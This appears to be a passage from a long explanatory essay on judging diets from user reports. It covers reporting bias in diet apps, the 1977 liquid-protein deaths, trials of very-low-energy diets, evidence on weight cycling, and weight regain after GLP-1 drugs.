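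The model assumes that people copy treatments without regard to results. If they strongly preferred treatments that worked, only effective ones would spread. Tanaka and colleagues think it is difficult to judge whether a treatment worked, since a stranger's illness may differ from one's own and might have cleared up without help. Unlike an app that ranks plans by reported success, one that ranks them by their number of current users comes close to copying without regard to results, because users may leave a plan once they no longer need it.

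### What newer systems do about silent users

Researchers and companies still collect people's accounts of what worked. For *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments*, Ribeiro and Zutshi (2026) built a program to find reports of better health in 43,111 comments on videos from 11 channels about low-carbohydrate diets. It found 1,790, or about 4% of the comments. Of the 500 they checked, 97.6% did describe an improvement. The program was designed to find only improvements, partly because people describe negative outcomes in more varied ways. A separate analysis of a sample found about 4.6 positive experiences for every negative one.

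The researchers acknowledge that people who improved may be more likely to comment and that people who quit may never return, and they warn against treating the comments as evidence that the diets work. Under the odds formula, the 4.6 would mean that 82% of dieters did well if the two groups were equally likely to comment, but only 32% if those who improved were ten times as likely to comment. Nobody can tell from the comments which figure is closer, because the number of viewers who tried the diet is unknown.

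Ribeiro and Zutshi also argue that missing a real success only reduces statistical power, whereas wrongly counting one can lead to false conclusions. That holds if the missed reports resemble the ones the program found. The program missed an estimated 44% of positive reports, and if people describe some kinds of improvement in less standard language, those kinds will look rarer than they are.

In March 2025, Google unveiled "What People Suggest", a search feature that used AI to organize health experiences people had shared in online discussions. KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers* (2026) reported its removal a year later. Google said it removed the feature to simplify the results page, not because of concerns about quality or safety, according to eWEEK's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026).

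Zhou and colleagues address a different defect in feedback, random noise. They model each signal a user gets from a program as the program's true effect on that user plus noise. They estimate that the noise was more than twice as large for programs built around a weight target, such as losing 5 kg in four weeks, as for programs that prescribe a specific behavior, such as walking two miles a day. They propose showing users several weeks of results at once, along with the experiences of similar people. In simulations, users who saw more weeks of results learned faster and stayed engaged longer.

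Averaging reduces random noise because the errors cancel, but it doesn't correct for missing reports from users who left. The harsh plan in the opening example would therefore keep its lead however many people tried it. Learning from similar people could make the problem worse if the only experiences available come from users who stayed.

Researchers who study recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, treat missing ratings and inaccurate ratings as separate problems. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists three standard corrections for missing ratings. One of them, inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to ratings that were less likely to be submitted. In the opening example, it would count each reported failure 10 times on the moderate plan and 20 times on the harsh one, which would recover the true success rates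 of 40% and 30%. This correction requires the share of failures that were reported, 10% on the moderate plan and 5% on the harsh one, which cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

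## What do crash diets achieve, and what do they cost?

The harsh diets in the examples so far were imaginary, but people have tried diets of a few hundred kilocalories a day for decades. A *crash diet* is severe food restriction for fast weight loss, usually without adequate nutrition or medical supervision. A *very-low-energy diet* provides less than 800 kilocalories a day, usually as formula products with added vitamins and minerals. Crash diets have killed people, while supervised very-low-energy diets are among the most effective dietary treatments for obesity. Both cause fast weight loss, so early weight loss is a poor way to tell them apart.

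### The liquid-protein deaths

In 1976 the book *The Last Chance Diet* popularized a diet of "liquid protein", a flavored solution made from collagen or gelatin. Reports of deaths soon reached the US Food and Drug Administration, which investigated with the Center for Disease Control. *Sudden death associated with very low calorie weight reduction regimens* (Sours, Frattali and colleagues, 1981) described 17 people who died between July 1977 and the first week of January 1978. Sixteen were women, and the median age was 35. They had lived on roughly 300 to 400 kcal a day for two to eight months and had lost a median of 39 kg, at 2.1 kg a week.

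To the dieters, the diet seemed to be working. All 17 had tried many times before to lose weight, and most felt "very well and pleased with their marked weight loss", although many had lost hair or become sensitive to cold. None had symptoms of heart failure before they collapsed. In the 11 who died under observation, doctors recorded ventricular arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms in the heart's main pumping chambers) that kept returning despite electric shocks and the usual drugs.

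The most likely explanation is that the diet starved the heart. A body short of energy and protein breaks down its own tissue, including heart muscle, and wasted heart muscle was the most consistent finding under the microscope. The hearts still weighed a normal amount for the dieters' body size, probably because obesity had enlarged them before the diet. Electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, showed a long *QT interval* in all nine people for whom it could be measured. This interval is the time the pumping chambers take to contract and reset electrically, and dangerous rhythms are more likely when it is long. The interval can lengthen further when a starved person starts eating again, which may be why seven of the 17 died in the early stages of refeeding.

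Two simpler explanations, low potassium and the poor quality of collagen as a protein, fit the deaths less well. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and six of the 11 people tested on admission to hospital had it. But people died whether they took a lot of potassium or none, and replacing it did not stop the arrhythmias. Collagen is a poor source of protein, but two of the dead had used powders based on milk proteins instead.

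Twelve of the 17 had some medical supervision, ranging from thorough care to occasional visits without laboratory tests. Supervision may have failed partly because the usual checks could not detect the problem. Sours and colleagues cite a study of six obese people who ate a 300-kcal collagen diet on a hospital ward. Continuous 24-hour recording found arrhythmias in three of them, some potentially life-threatening, that the standard weekly electrocardiograms had missed.

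The researchers judged it highly probable that the diets caused the deaths, because young people with healthy coronary arteries had died in the same unusual way during the six months when the diet was in fashion. But the 17 cases resemble each other partly because the researchers selected them to fit a pattern. They started with 58 voluntary reports and excluded 26 deaths to which an existing disease may have contributed, along with others whose histories were unreliable or incomplete.

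Case reports also omit how many people followed the diet, so although they are good evidence that such a diet can kill, they cannot show how often it does. Seventeen deaths would mean a risk of about 1 in 590 if 10,000 people had followed it for months, but about 1 in 29,000 if 500,000 had. Nor do the reports show how many equally heavy people of the same age would have died suddenly without dieting.

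### A severe diet in a randomized trial

A randomized trial can compare severe and moderate diets fairly, though it will usually be too small to detect rare deaths. *Effect of Weight Loss via Severe vs Moderate Energy Restriction* (Seimon, Wild-Taylor and colleagues, 2019) describes the TEMPO Diet Trial in Sydney, which randomly assigned 101 postmenopausal women with obesity to one of two year-long programs. The moderate group ate ordinary food and aimed for 25 to 35% less energy than they used. The severe group replaced their meals with shakes and soups for four months, aiming for 65 to 75% less, then followed the moderate diet for the other eight.

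| Result at 12 months | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weight | −15.3 kg | −8.4 kg |
| Change in fat | −10.2 kg | −5.5 kg |
| Change in lean mass | −3.2 kg | −2.1 kg |
| Change in hip bone density | about −3.3% | about −1.3% |
| Women who lost at least 10% of their weight, counting dropouts as failures | 82% | 27% |
| Women who dropped out | 4 of 50 | 12 of 51 |

Lean mass here means soft tissue other than fat, including muscle, organs and water. The severe group lost about 1.5 times as much lean mass as the moderate group, mostly because it lost 1.8 times as much weight overall. Lean mass made up about 21% of the weight lost in the severe group and 25% in the moderate group. When the researchers adjusted for body weight, the severe group had less lean mass at four months but not at six or twelve. Grip strength did not differ between the groups at any point.

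Bone loss is a more serious concern, because the severe group's greater weight loss did not account for its greater bone loss at the hip. The moderate group lost about as much hip bone as women typically lose in a year soon after menopause. The severe group lost about 2.5 times as much in percentage terms, or about twice as much in grams per square centimeter (0.032 versus 0.015). Hip bone density in the severe group was still falling at twelve months, although weight loss had leveled off by the sixth. The groups did not differ significantly in bone density changes at the spine or in the body as a whole.

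Bone density is itself a surrogate endpoint for outcomes that matter to patients, such as hip fractures. The trial did not measure fractures, and bone scans can be inaccurate when the surrounding soft tissue changes a lot. The extra loss is a reason for caution, especially for women whose bones are already thin, but it doesn't show that the severe diet caused more fractures.

The severe diet also kept more of its participants, so its good results don't come from ignoring people who quit. Even RP Strength's score, which is lower when more people drop out, would be roughly 14 for the severe diet and 6 for the moderate one.

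*Postmenopausal women's experiences of weight maintenance following a very low energy diet* (Harper, Maher and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 15 women who had followed the severe diet in a university trial. The women found the fast loss motivating and liked not having to plan meals. They also said that being in a university trial made the diet feel safe. One woman had lost 22.9% of her weight at four months but was only 6% below her starting weight at two years. She was angry with herself, yet confident that she could do it again. The interviews probably give too favourable a picture, because the women interviewed had lost an average of 18.2 kg at 16 weeks, compared with 15.5 kg for those who declined or did not reply.

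According to *3-Year effect of weight loss via severe versus moderate energy restriction* (2020), the severe diet's advantage lasted, with 42% of the severe group and 16% of the moderate group still at least 10% below their starting weight after three years. The severe group had lost about twice as much hip bone density as the moderate group, but all of that loss had occurred in the first year. An app that ranked the two diets by early weight loss would have picked the one with better weight results at three years, but it would have had no information about bone loss.

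### Gallstones in a commercial program

Two women in TEMPO's severe group developed gallstones and none in the moderate group did, but two cases are too few to estimate a risk. *Risk of symptomatic gallstones and cholecystectomy after a very-low-calorie diet* (Johansson, Sundström and colleagues, 2013), a much larger Swedish study, followed customers of the weight-loss company Itrim. Some consumed only formula, at 500 kcal a day, for 6 to 10 weeks. Others combined formula with ordinary meals, at 1,200 to 1,500 kcal a day, for up to three months. Both groups then entered the same nine-month maintenance program. The researchers matched 3,320 people on the stricter diet with the same number on the milder one by age, sex, body mass index, waist size and history of gallstones.

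Over the year, 48 people on the 500-kcal diet and 14 on the milder diet needed hospital care for gallstones. The rates were 152 and 44 cases per 10,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). At any given time, people on the stricter diet needed this care at 3.4 times the rate of those on the milder one (the hazard ratio), with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.3. There was one extra hospital case for every 92 people on the stricter diet. Surgeons removed the gallbladders of 29 people in the stricter group and 9 in the milder one.

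But people on the stricter diet had lost more weight after a year (11.1 kg, compared with 8.1 kg on the milder diet), and slightly more of them finished the program (82% against 78%). Whether losing about 3 kg more justifies a 1-in-92 chance of hospital care for gallstones depends on how much a person needs to lose the weight.

Customers chose their own diets, so the diet may not explain the whole difference in risk. People on the 500-kcal diet were less likely to be taking drugs for diabetes or high blood pressure, possibly because the company screened them first. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in ways the study did not record, such as family history or earlier crash diets. An unrecorded factor could produce a ratio of 3.4 by itself only if it were strongly linked to gallstones and much more common in the stricter group.

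The link to gallstones is also biologically plausible. Rapid weight loss raises the concentration of cholesterol in bile, and a diet with very little fat makes the gallbladder empty less often, so crystals have time to grow into stones. Adjusting for weight lost in the first three months reduced the hazard ratio from 3.4 to 2.5. This suggests some of the risk comes from losing weight quickly and some from the diet itself, or from confounding the study could not remove.

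The cases came from Sweden's national patient register, so customers who quit the program and went to hospital a month later were still included. An app that relied on its own users' answers would have missed them. One person on the 500-kcal diet died of an unknown cause after the weight-loss phase, but one death is too few to draw any conclusion from.

### Does fast weight loss come back faster?

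Doctors have long advised gradual weight loss, partly because many believe that weight lost quickly returns quickly. In *The effect of rate of weight loss on long-term weight management*, Purcell, Sumithran and colleagues (2014) tested this belief by randomly assigning 200 obese adults in Melbourne to a rapid 12-week program or a gradual 36-week one, both aiming for a 15% weight loss. The rapid program allowed 450 to 800 kcal a day, mostly as formula, according to MDedge's *Fast and Furious*, a review of the trial. The gradual program cut 400 to 500 kcal from normal daily intake.

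In the rapid group, 81% of participants lost at least 12.5% of their weight, compared with 50% in the gradual group. Those who lost that much then spent 144 weeks on a maintenance diet. The speed of the original loss made no detectable difference to how much they regained. Among people who completed the maintenance phase, the rapid group regained 70.5% of the lost weight and the gradual group 71.2%. Including dropouts, the figure was 76.3% for both groups.

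The comparison of regain includes only people who had reached the target, so randomization does not fully protect it from bias. The half of the gradual group that reached the target may have been more disciplined than the 81% of the rapid group that did. That difference would favor the gradual diet, yet the gradual diet did no better at preventing regain. The result may not apply to everyone, because the participants were healthy, had no diabetes, and saw the same dietitian throughout. MDedge also suggests that the team's expertise in obesity may explain the good results and few complications.

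People regained weight after both diets. Those who finished the trial had lost roughly 14.6 kg and kept off a little over 4 kg. Regain is common after all kinds of diets. *Four-year follow-up of weight loss maintenance using electronic medical record data* cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies in which people regained about 56% of their lost weight within two years and 79% within five. Whether regaining weight harms people beyond returning them to where they started is disputed.

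Studies differ on whether very-low-energy diets produce usefully greater long-term weight loss than milder ones. In October 2026, *International Society of Sports Nutrition position stand* (Aragon, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) concluded that they have no long-term advantage. It cites a pooled analysis of trials that added a very-low-energy diet to a behavioral program. Adding the diet increased weight loss by 3.9 kg after one year, 1.4 kg after two, and 1.3 kg after three to five, though the last difference could have been due to chance. TEMPO and DROPLET both found larger lasting advantages. DROPLET tested total diet replacement, in which a formula diet takes the place of all ordinary food. *Extended follow-up of a short total diet replacement programme* reports that after three years, people on the formula had still lost 3.3 kg more than the comparison group, although they had regained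 more weight.

So the early lead in weight loss usually shrinks, sometimes to almost nothing, but these trials don't show it reversing. The invented plan B did much better at eight weeks and no better at two years. Real very-low-energy diets do at least that well on weight, so any argument against them has to be based on their other harms.

### Diabetes remission

Some early results of strict dieting matter to patients in their own right. The Diabetes Remission Clinical Trial (DiRECT), run in ordinary doctors' practices in Britain, enrolled 298 people diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within the previous six years. The treatment group had only soups and shakes for 12 to 20 weeks, at 825 to 853 kcal a day. That is slightly above the 800-kcal limit often used to define a very-low-energy diet, although researchers often discuss the two kinds of diet together. Staff then reintroduced ordinary food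 over two to eight weeks, and offered short "rescue" periods of soups and shakes if participants regained weight or their diabetes returned.

The review *Energy-restricted interventions are effective* reports that after one year, the treatment group had lost 10 kg and the control group 1 kg. Davies, Grieve and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of the diabetes remission clinical trial (DiRECT)/Counterweight-Plus weight management programme*, report that 46% of the treatment group were in remission at one year and 36% at two. Remission means that blood sugar stays below the diabetic range without diabetes drugs. According to Noronha, Thom and Lean (2022), in *Total Diet Replacement Within an Integrated Intensive Lifestyle Intervention*, remission usually requires losing 10 to 15% of body weight. Most people would struggle to lose that much on a mild diet.

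Most of the remissions did not last. At five years, 10% of treated participants with available data were in remission, compared with 5% of the control group. The difference is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to continue after the second year, and by then the researchers had also encouraged the control group to manage their weight.

Even temporary remission seems to have been worthwhile. Davies and colleagues estimate that the treatment cost £1,691 per person over five years and saved £2,091 in other healthcare costs, mainly through fewer hospital admissions. A one-year measure would have greatly overstated how many people stayed in remission, but it would still have pointed to a treatment that did more good than usual care.

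### What separates a treatment from a dangerous diet

The strict phases of these diets differed in several ways at once, so no study can say which difference prevented deaths.

| Diet | Daily energy | Length of strict phase | Food | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-protein deaths | 300–400 kcal | 2–8 months | Mostly collagen or gelatin solution, with vitamin pills | None for 5 of 17; variable for the rest |
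| Swedish program | 500 kcal | 6–10 weeks | Formula approved as a sole source of food | Company health coaches |
| Melbourne trial | 450–800 kcal | 12 weeks | Commercial formula | Dietitian every two weeks |
| TEMPO | 65–75% below energy use | Up to 16 weeks | Formula with added whey protein | Dietitian about every two weeks |
| DiRECT | 825–853 kcal | 12–20 weeks | Formula | Trained practice staff, about 8 visits |

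The liquid-protein dieters ate the least, and half of them stayed on the diet for five months or longer. But length alone doesn't distinguish their diet from the others, because some died after only two or three months, which is shorter than the strict phase of TEMPO or DiRECT.

Modern formulas are clearly better than flavored gelatin. Aragon and colleagues describe products fortified with vitamins, minerals and essential fatty acids that provide 0.8 to 1.5 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day. They report that sudden deaths and other serious harms were more common in earlier research, and that a recent review of 17 studies found one non-fatal heart attack and no other major adverse events. These findings are less reassuring about rare dangers than about common ones, because even if 3,000 people try a diet and none die, the true risk of death could be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

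Good supervision includes adjusting medication as well as recording weight. DiRECT stopped participants' oral drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure at the start and restarted them if measurements showed they were needed. Someone who eats far less but keeps taking the same pills can end up with dangerously low blood sugar or blood pressure. Seven of the liquid-protein dieters died while returning to ordinary food, so that stage needs care too.

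Trials also screen out people for whom the diet would be too risky. According to *Using trials of caloric restriction and bariatric surgery*, which used samples from DiRECT, that trial excluded people who were pregnant or had an eating disorder, heart failure or a recent heart attack, among others. The good results therefore don't show how safe the diet would be for them.

For someone with an eating disorder, rapid weight loss can be a sign that the illness is getting worse, even if the person reports it as a success. *Rationale and Protocol for a Randomized Controlled Trial*, which describes the design of TEMPO, lists concern about eating-disorder behaviors as a possible reason clinicians avoid very-low-energy diets. Sticking closely to a diet is not necessarily a good sign either. Relatives and friends described all 17 liquid-protein dieters as compulsively strict about the diet.

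Lean people have less fat to lose, so more of the weight they lose comes from lean tissue. In their position stand, Aragon and colleagues cite a three-week trial in which normal-weight people ate 40% less energy than they needed, about half the deficit of a very-low-energy diet. At an ordinary protein intake, lean tissue made up 58% of the weight they lost. Doubling the protein reduced that share to 30%, and tripling it reduced it to 36%. In TEMPO, where the women had obesity and a much larger deficit, the share was about 21%. Aragon and colleagues call very-low-energy diets inappropriate for lean people and suggest that athletes lose no more than 0.5 to 1% of their body weight a week. RP Strength's 1% cap is at the top of that range.

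A severe diet can be dangerous even for people who start at a high weight. The liquid-protein dieters had a median starting weight of 106.5 kg, and most were still heavy when they died.

### What an eight-week report would detect

Suppose the diet app from the first example had asked all these dieters "Did it work?" after eight weeks.

| Harm | When it appeared | Would the answers reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
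| Constipation, tiredness, dizziness | During the diet | Only if the dieter minded them more than they liked the weight loss |
| Gallstones needing hospital care | 37 of 48 cases after the third month | Mostly not |
| Extra loss of hip bone | Clear difference only at 12 months | No, because it causes no symptoms and takes a scan to find |
| Fatal arrhythmia | After 2 to 8 months of dieting | Almost never |
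| Regained weight | Over months and years | No |

Gallstones would barely lower the 500-kcal diet's success rate. Of the 3,320 people on the diet, 11 needed hospital care for gallstones in the first three months. Even if all 11 cases had occurred by week eight and all 11 people had answered no, the success rate would have fallen by a third of a percentage point. The strict diet's lead in yes answers would probably have been far larger, since the severe group in TEMPO had lost 6.3 kg after one month, compared with 3.1 kg in the moderate group.

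All 17 people who died on the liquid-protein diets had followed them for about two months or longer. At the median rate of loss, they would have been about 17 kg lighter after two months. Nearly all could have answered the app's question before they died. Most would probably have said yes, and their deaths would not have changed those answers.

Asking users for their weight instead of a yes or no would not have revealed the danger either. The people who died had lost a median of 2.1 kg a week, which is within the 1.5 to 2.5 kg that Aragon and colleagues give as typical of very-low-energy diets today. To distinguish the fatal diets from today's, the app would need data on what its users were eating, how long they had been dieting, what medicines they took, and whether anyone was monitoring their hearts.

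## Does losing weight and regaining it do harm?

Most people who lose weight on a diet regain much of it, and many of them diet again. Researchers disagree about whether this *weight cycling*, or yo-yo dieting, harms people, partly because "harm" can mean three things. It can mean that the benefits of losing weight disappear when the weight returns, that people are less healthy after regaining it than if they had never dieted, or that each further round of loss and regain does additional damage.

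If regaining weight only erases the benefit of losing it, the dieter ends up no worse off than if they had never tried, apart from the effort and disappointment. Lasting damage from one or more rounds of loss and regain would be a reason not to start. To detect such damage, researchers have to compare dieters with similar people of the same age who did not diet. Comparing dieters with their younger selves isn't enough, because people who never diet also lose muscle and often gain weight as they age.

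### The link with disease

*The Impact of Weight Cycling on Health and Obesity* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest version of the claim, that weight cycling (repeatedly losing and regaining weight) is worse than staying obese. But many of the mechanisms it proposes come from experiments on mice. In some of those experiments, weight cycling inflamed fat tissue and impaired the cells that make insulin.

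The human evidence is mostly observational. *Weight Trajectory Impacts Risk for 10 Distinct Cardiometabolic Diseases* (Swartz, Wood and colleagues, 2025) used medical records to sort 83,261 adults treated at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee by how their weight changed over five years. A "cycler" had lost at least 5% of body weight and regained it at least once, while a "stable" patient had stayed within 5%. By these definitions, 54% of patients were cyclers and only 9.5% were stable.

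The researchers then counted new diagnoses over a median of 5.2 more years. For each disease, they excluded anyone who already had it. They adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, height, starting body mass index, smoking, relevant medications and the number of times each patient was weighed. The table gives hazard ratios relative to stable patients, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Disease | Cyclers | Gained weight | Lost weight |
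|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.31–1.82) | 1.29 (1.08–1.55) | 1.32 (1.10–1.58) |
| Sleep apnea | 1.28 (1.15–1.42) | 1.49 (1.33–1.66) | 0.88 (0.77–1.00) |
| Fatty liver disease | 1.28 (1.08–1.51) | Raised, but less than in cyclers | No clear difference |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.23 (1.10–1.38) | Raised more than in cyclers | No clear difference |
| Coronary artery disease | 0.98 (0.87–1.10) | 0.93 (0.81–1.05) | 0.98 (0.86–1.13) |
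| Heart attack | 0.90 (0.79–1.01) | 0.90 (0.78–1.03) | 0.97 (0.85–1.12) |

Whether these figures count against dieting depends on what would have happened without the diet. Few patients kept a stable weight for five years, and more than twice as many simply gained weight. For diabetes and sleep apnea, those who gained did worse than those who cycled. So someone who would otherwise have kept gaining might be better off cycling, at least for those two diseases.

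The heart failure result is the most worrying, but it is hardest to interpret because patients who lost weight without regaining it also had a raised risk. Patients counted as cyclers after a single loss and regain, so the study can't show whether more cycles do more harm.

### Muscle loss in older adults

Muscle loss is a particular concern in older people, who may already be close to the point where weakness limits what they can do. *Weight cycling and its effects on muscle mass, sarcopenia and sarcopenic obesity* (Zamboni, Giani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies of how weight loss and regain change fat and lean tissue. One study followed 78 women aged 50 to 70 through a five-month diet and the year after it. Women who regained weight had lost 0.26 kg of lean tissue for every kilogram of fat lost, but regained only 0.12 kg for every kilogram of fat regained. At those rates, a woman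 who lost and regained 10 kg of fat would end up with 1.4 kg less lean tissue.

Another study followed 622 adults with an average age of 64 in a program that encouraged walking but did not prescribe a diet. Those who lost at least 5% of their weight in the first year and regained it in the second ended up with 1.5 kg less lean mass and no less fat. Zamboni and colleagues classify this weight loss as involuntary, so illness may explain part of it.

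The Look AHEAD trial gives a better idea of what would have happened without the diet, because it randomly assigned adults with type 2 diabetes to either an intensive weight-loss program or a control group that received general health education. Researchers measured body composition in 1,019 participants. The intensive group lost more fat and more lean tissue than the control group in the first year. Over the next seven years they regained the fat but kept losing lean tissue, and ended up close to the control group.

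Zamboni and colleagues take this as evidence that lost muscle doesn't fully return. Diabetes on the Net, a journal site for clinicians, describes the opposite reading, that aging caused the decline, since lean mass fell in the control group too. Both can be right, because participants had less lean tissue than when they started, but not clearly less than if they had never joined the program.

That is reassuring only about quantity. Reid and Bhasin (2025), in *Moving beyond the scale*, point out that in the same trial, people whose weight cycled or who regained weight had weaker muscles and poorer physical function after about eight years than people with steadier weights. But nobody assigned participants to regain weight, and those who did may have been less healthy or less active to begin with.

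The few experiments on repeated cycles are very small. Eleven women with obesity went through three rounds of dieting and regain in 18 weeks without a significant change in body composition. In five young women of normal weight, lean mass recovered after one cycle but not after a second. A larger study of 207 adults with obesity found that those who recalled six or more cycles had 3.8 times the risk of low muscle mass. Repeated dieting and regain may have reduced their muscle, but people with little muscle also burn less energy, which could make them more likely to regain weight and diet again.

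### The case that cycling is harmless

In May 2026 the obesity researchers Faidon Magkos and Norbert Stefan argued in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* that there is no convincing evidence that repeatedly losing and regaining weight itself causes lasting harm in people with obesity. Their article is an invited Personal View, which gives their own reading of the human and animal research. According to *Is “Yo‑Yo Dieting” Really Harmful?*, a press release from Stefan's institute, DZD, the supposed harms largely disappear once researchers account for existing illness, aging and total exposure to obesity. Magkos says that regaining weight brings people back toward their baseline risk but does not raise it beyond that level.

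Total exposure to obesity means how heavy someone has been and for how long. Two patients may both have a body mass index of 32 when a study begins, but one has been that heavy for two years and the other for twenty, with several failed diets along the way. The second patient has the higher risk even if the diets did no damage. Swartz and colleagues adjusted for body mass index at the start of their five-year window, which would not capture this difference. DZD reports that in several large studies, cycling no longer predicted diabetes or cardiovascular disease after researchers adjusted for average weight over time.

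That adjustment could also hide a harm. If weight cycling raises people's weight over the years, their higher average weight is part of the harm, and adjusting for it removes that part from the result. Magkos and Stefan find no robust evidence that cycling does this in people with obesity. Zamboni and colleagues report that the link between cycling and later weight gain is stronger in people of normal weight, so Magkos and Stefan's finding may not apply to them.

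Magkos and Stefan also point out that most people who eventually keep weight off had failed before. Diabetes on the Net puts the share at 90%. But this figure covers only people who eventually succeeded, so it doesn't show that failed attempts help unless the share is lower among people who never succeeded.

More research is needed on older people, very large weight losses, and frequent or repeated cycles of loss and regain, according to Diabetes on the Net. Lasting muscle loss seems most plausible in these cases, so the lack of convincing evidence of harm is more reassuring for a middle-aged person with obesity who is considering another diet than for a frail 75-year-old.

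### How illness can make cycling look harmful

Suppose some people have undiagnosed early heart disease that makes their weight fluctuate. A failing heart makes the body retain fluid, for example, and illness can reduce appetite for months. Their records show a loss and a regain, and a few years later a doctor diagnoses heart failure. Because the weight cycle comes before the diagnosis in the data, it looks like the cause of the heart failure.

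An invented population of 10,000 includes 1,000 people with hidden heart disease. Of those, 80% lose and regain weight, compared with 50% of healthy people. Later, 15% of people with hidden disease and 2% of healthy people develop heart failure, whether or not they lost and regained weight.

| | Weight cyclers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People with hidden heart disease | 800 | 200 |
| Healthy people | 4,500 | 4,500 |
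| Later heart failure, hidden disease | 120 | 30 |
| Later heart failure, healthy | 90 | 90 |
| Share with heart failure | 210/5,300 = 4.0% | 120/4,700 = 2.6% |

The weight cyclers' risk is about 1.55 times everyone else's, even though cycling has no effect on risk in this example. Adjusting for age, smoking or medication would reduce this bias only to the extent that those factors predict who has the hidden disease.

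The Vanderbilt records fit this explanation fairly well. By the end of the five-year window, 6.5% of cyclers already had a diagnosis of heart failure, compared with 2.1% of stable patients. Swartz and colleagues excluded those patients from the heart failure analysis, but they could not exclude people with undiagnosed disease. They acknowledge that a large weight change may be an early sign of heart failure, and that they could not fully separate deliberate from unintended weight loss.

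Cyclers also had their weight recorded more often, a median of 17 times compared with 10 for stable patients. Frequent visits give doctors more chances to record a cycle and to diagnose a disease. This might explain why cycling was associated with conditions that doctors often find through routine checks, but not with heart attacks. The researchers offer another possibility, that five years of follow-up was too short because artery disease takes decades to develop, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

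A randomized trial could settle the matter by assigning people with obesity to one of three groups: no weight-loss treatment, one course of treatment, or repeated courses with breaks long enough for weight to return. Researchers would follow everyone for years, including those who quit, and compare the groups as originally assigned. Hidden illness would be about equally common in each group, so it could not create a difference. Comparing one course with no treatment would show whether a single cycle leaves people worse off, and comparing repeated courses with one would show whether further cycles add damage.

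Such a trial would need roughly 3,200 people per group to detect a 54% rise in heart failure, by a standard calculation that assumes 2.1% of untreated people develop it, as in Vanderbilt's stable group. Detecting changes in muscle and strength would take far fewer people.

### Regain after weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide have made the question more urgent. They reduce appetite by imitating gut hormones, including GLP-1, which gives them their name. About half of patients stop taking the drugs within a year and three quarters within two, according to the University of Cambridge.

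Three analyses published in 2026 pooled trial data to estimate weight regain after people stop taking weight-loss drugs. *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues) covered 37 studies of old and new drugs. *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Budini, Luo and colleagues) modeled six large trials. *Weight Regain Trajectories After Discontinuation of Semaglutide or Tirzepatide* (Kow, Thiruchelvam and colleagues) reanalyzed the studies in West and colleagues' review that tested the two newest drugs.

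| Analysis | People who stopped a drug | Share of lost weight regained after one year | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, newest drugs | 1,776 | About 67% (9.9 of 14.7 kg) | All of it by 1.5 years |
| Budini and colleagues | 3,236 | 60% | Levels off at about 75% |
| Kow and colleagues | The same 1,776 | About 80% | All of it by 15 months |

The projections differ mainly because the researchers assumed different shapes for the regain. West and Kow used a straight line, which has to reach the starting weight eventually. Budini and colleagues used a curve that flattens:

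*share regained after t weeks = 75.3% × (1 − e^(−0.0302t))*

This gives 60% at one year and 72% at two. The trials behind all three analyses followed people for at most a year after they stopped, so nobody yet knows which shape is right.

People regained weight more slowly after diet and exercise programs than after weight-loss drugs. West and colleagues estimate that they regained 0.1 kg a month after the programs and 0.8 kg a month after the newest drugs. The difference between drugs and programs remained when they compared people who had lost the same amount. After weight-loss drugs of all kinds, they project that blood pressure, blood sugar and blood fats return to their starting levels within 1.4 years. Some improvement in such markers lasted at least five years after behavioral programs.

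*Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Marchetti, Campisano and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies found in a search up to September 2026. In one of the best trials in the review, people who switched from tirzepatide to a placebo gained 14.0% in a year, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5%. This comparison shows the effect of stopping rather than continuing, but not whether people who stopped were worse off than if they had never started. In an extension of a semaglutide trial, participants were still 5.6% below their original weight a year after stopping. None of the studies in the review was designed to measure heart attacks or strokes after stopping.

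So far, the drug trials show a fading benefit rather than lasting damage. The main uncertainty is what the regained weight consists of. Diabetes on the Net reports that lean tissue typically makes up 20 to 40% of the weight lost on drugs and 20 to 50% of the weight regained. Within those ranges, someone who loses and regains 10 kg could end up with anywhere from 2 kg less lean tissue than at the start to 3 kg more. Reid and Bhasin note that many of the main drug trials included few older adults, for whom losing 2 kg of lean tissue would matter most.

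### Counting one person several times

A system that learns from weight loss can go wrong even if Magkos and Stefan are right that weight cycling is harmless. Suppose an app records a success for every 5% loss and measures each new attempt from a new baseline, much as ACCESS does each year.

Two hypothetical programs each start with 100 new users and run for three years. On the steady program, 50 users lose 5% of their body weight and keep it off. On the rebound program, 60 users lose 5% each year, regain it by year's end and start again. On both programs, users who fail to lose 5% don't return.

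| | Steady program | Rebound program |
|---|---|---|
| Successes recorded | 50 | 180 |
| Attempts | 100 | 220 |
| Success rate per attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Users lighter after three years | 50 | 0 |
| Average weight reduction over the three years, all users | About 2.5% | About 1.5% |

The rebound program does some good, since its users spend part of each year lighter. But it does less good than the steady program and has more than three times as many successes. Dividing successes by attempts doesn't fix this, because the users who come back are those who succeeded the first time, and their repeat attempts raise the success rate from 60% to 82%. Successful users of the steady program have no reason to start again.

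Every answer in this example is accurate and no user is harmed, so neither honest reporting nor a safety check would reveal the error. The faster a program's effect fades, the sooner the app can count the same person as a success again. If weight cycling does turn out to damage muscle in older people, the app would be steering them toward the program that causes the most weight cycling.

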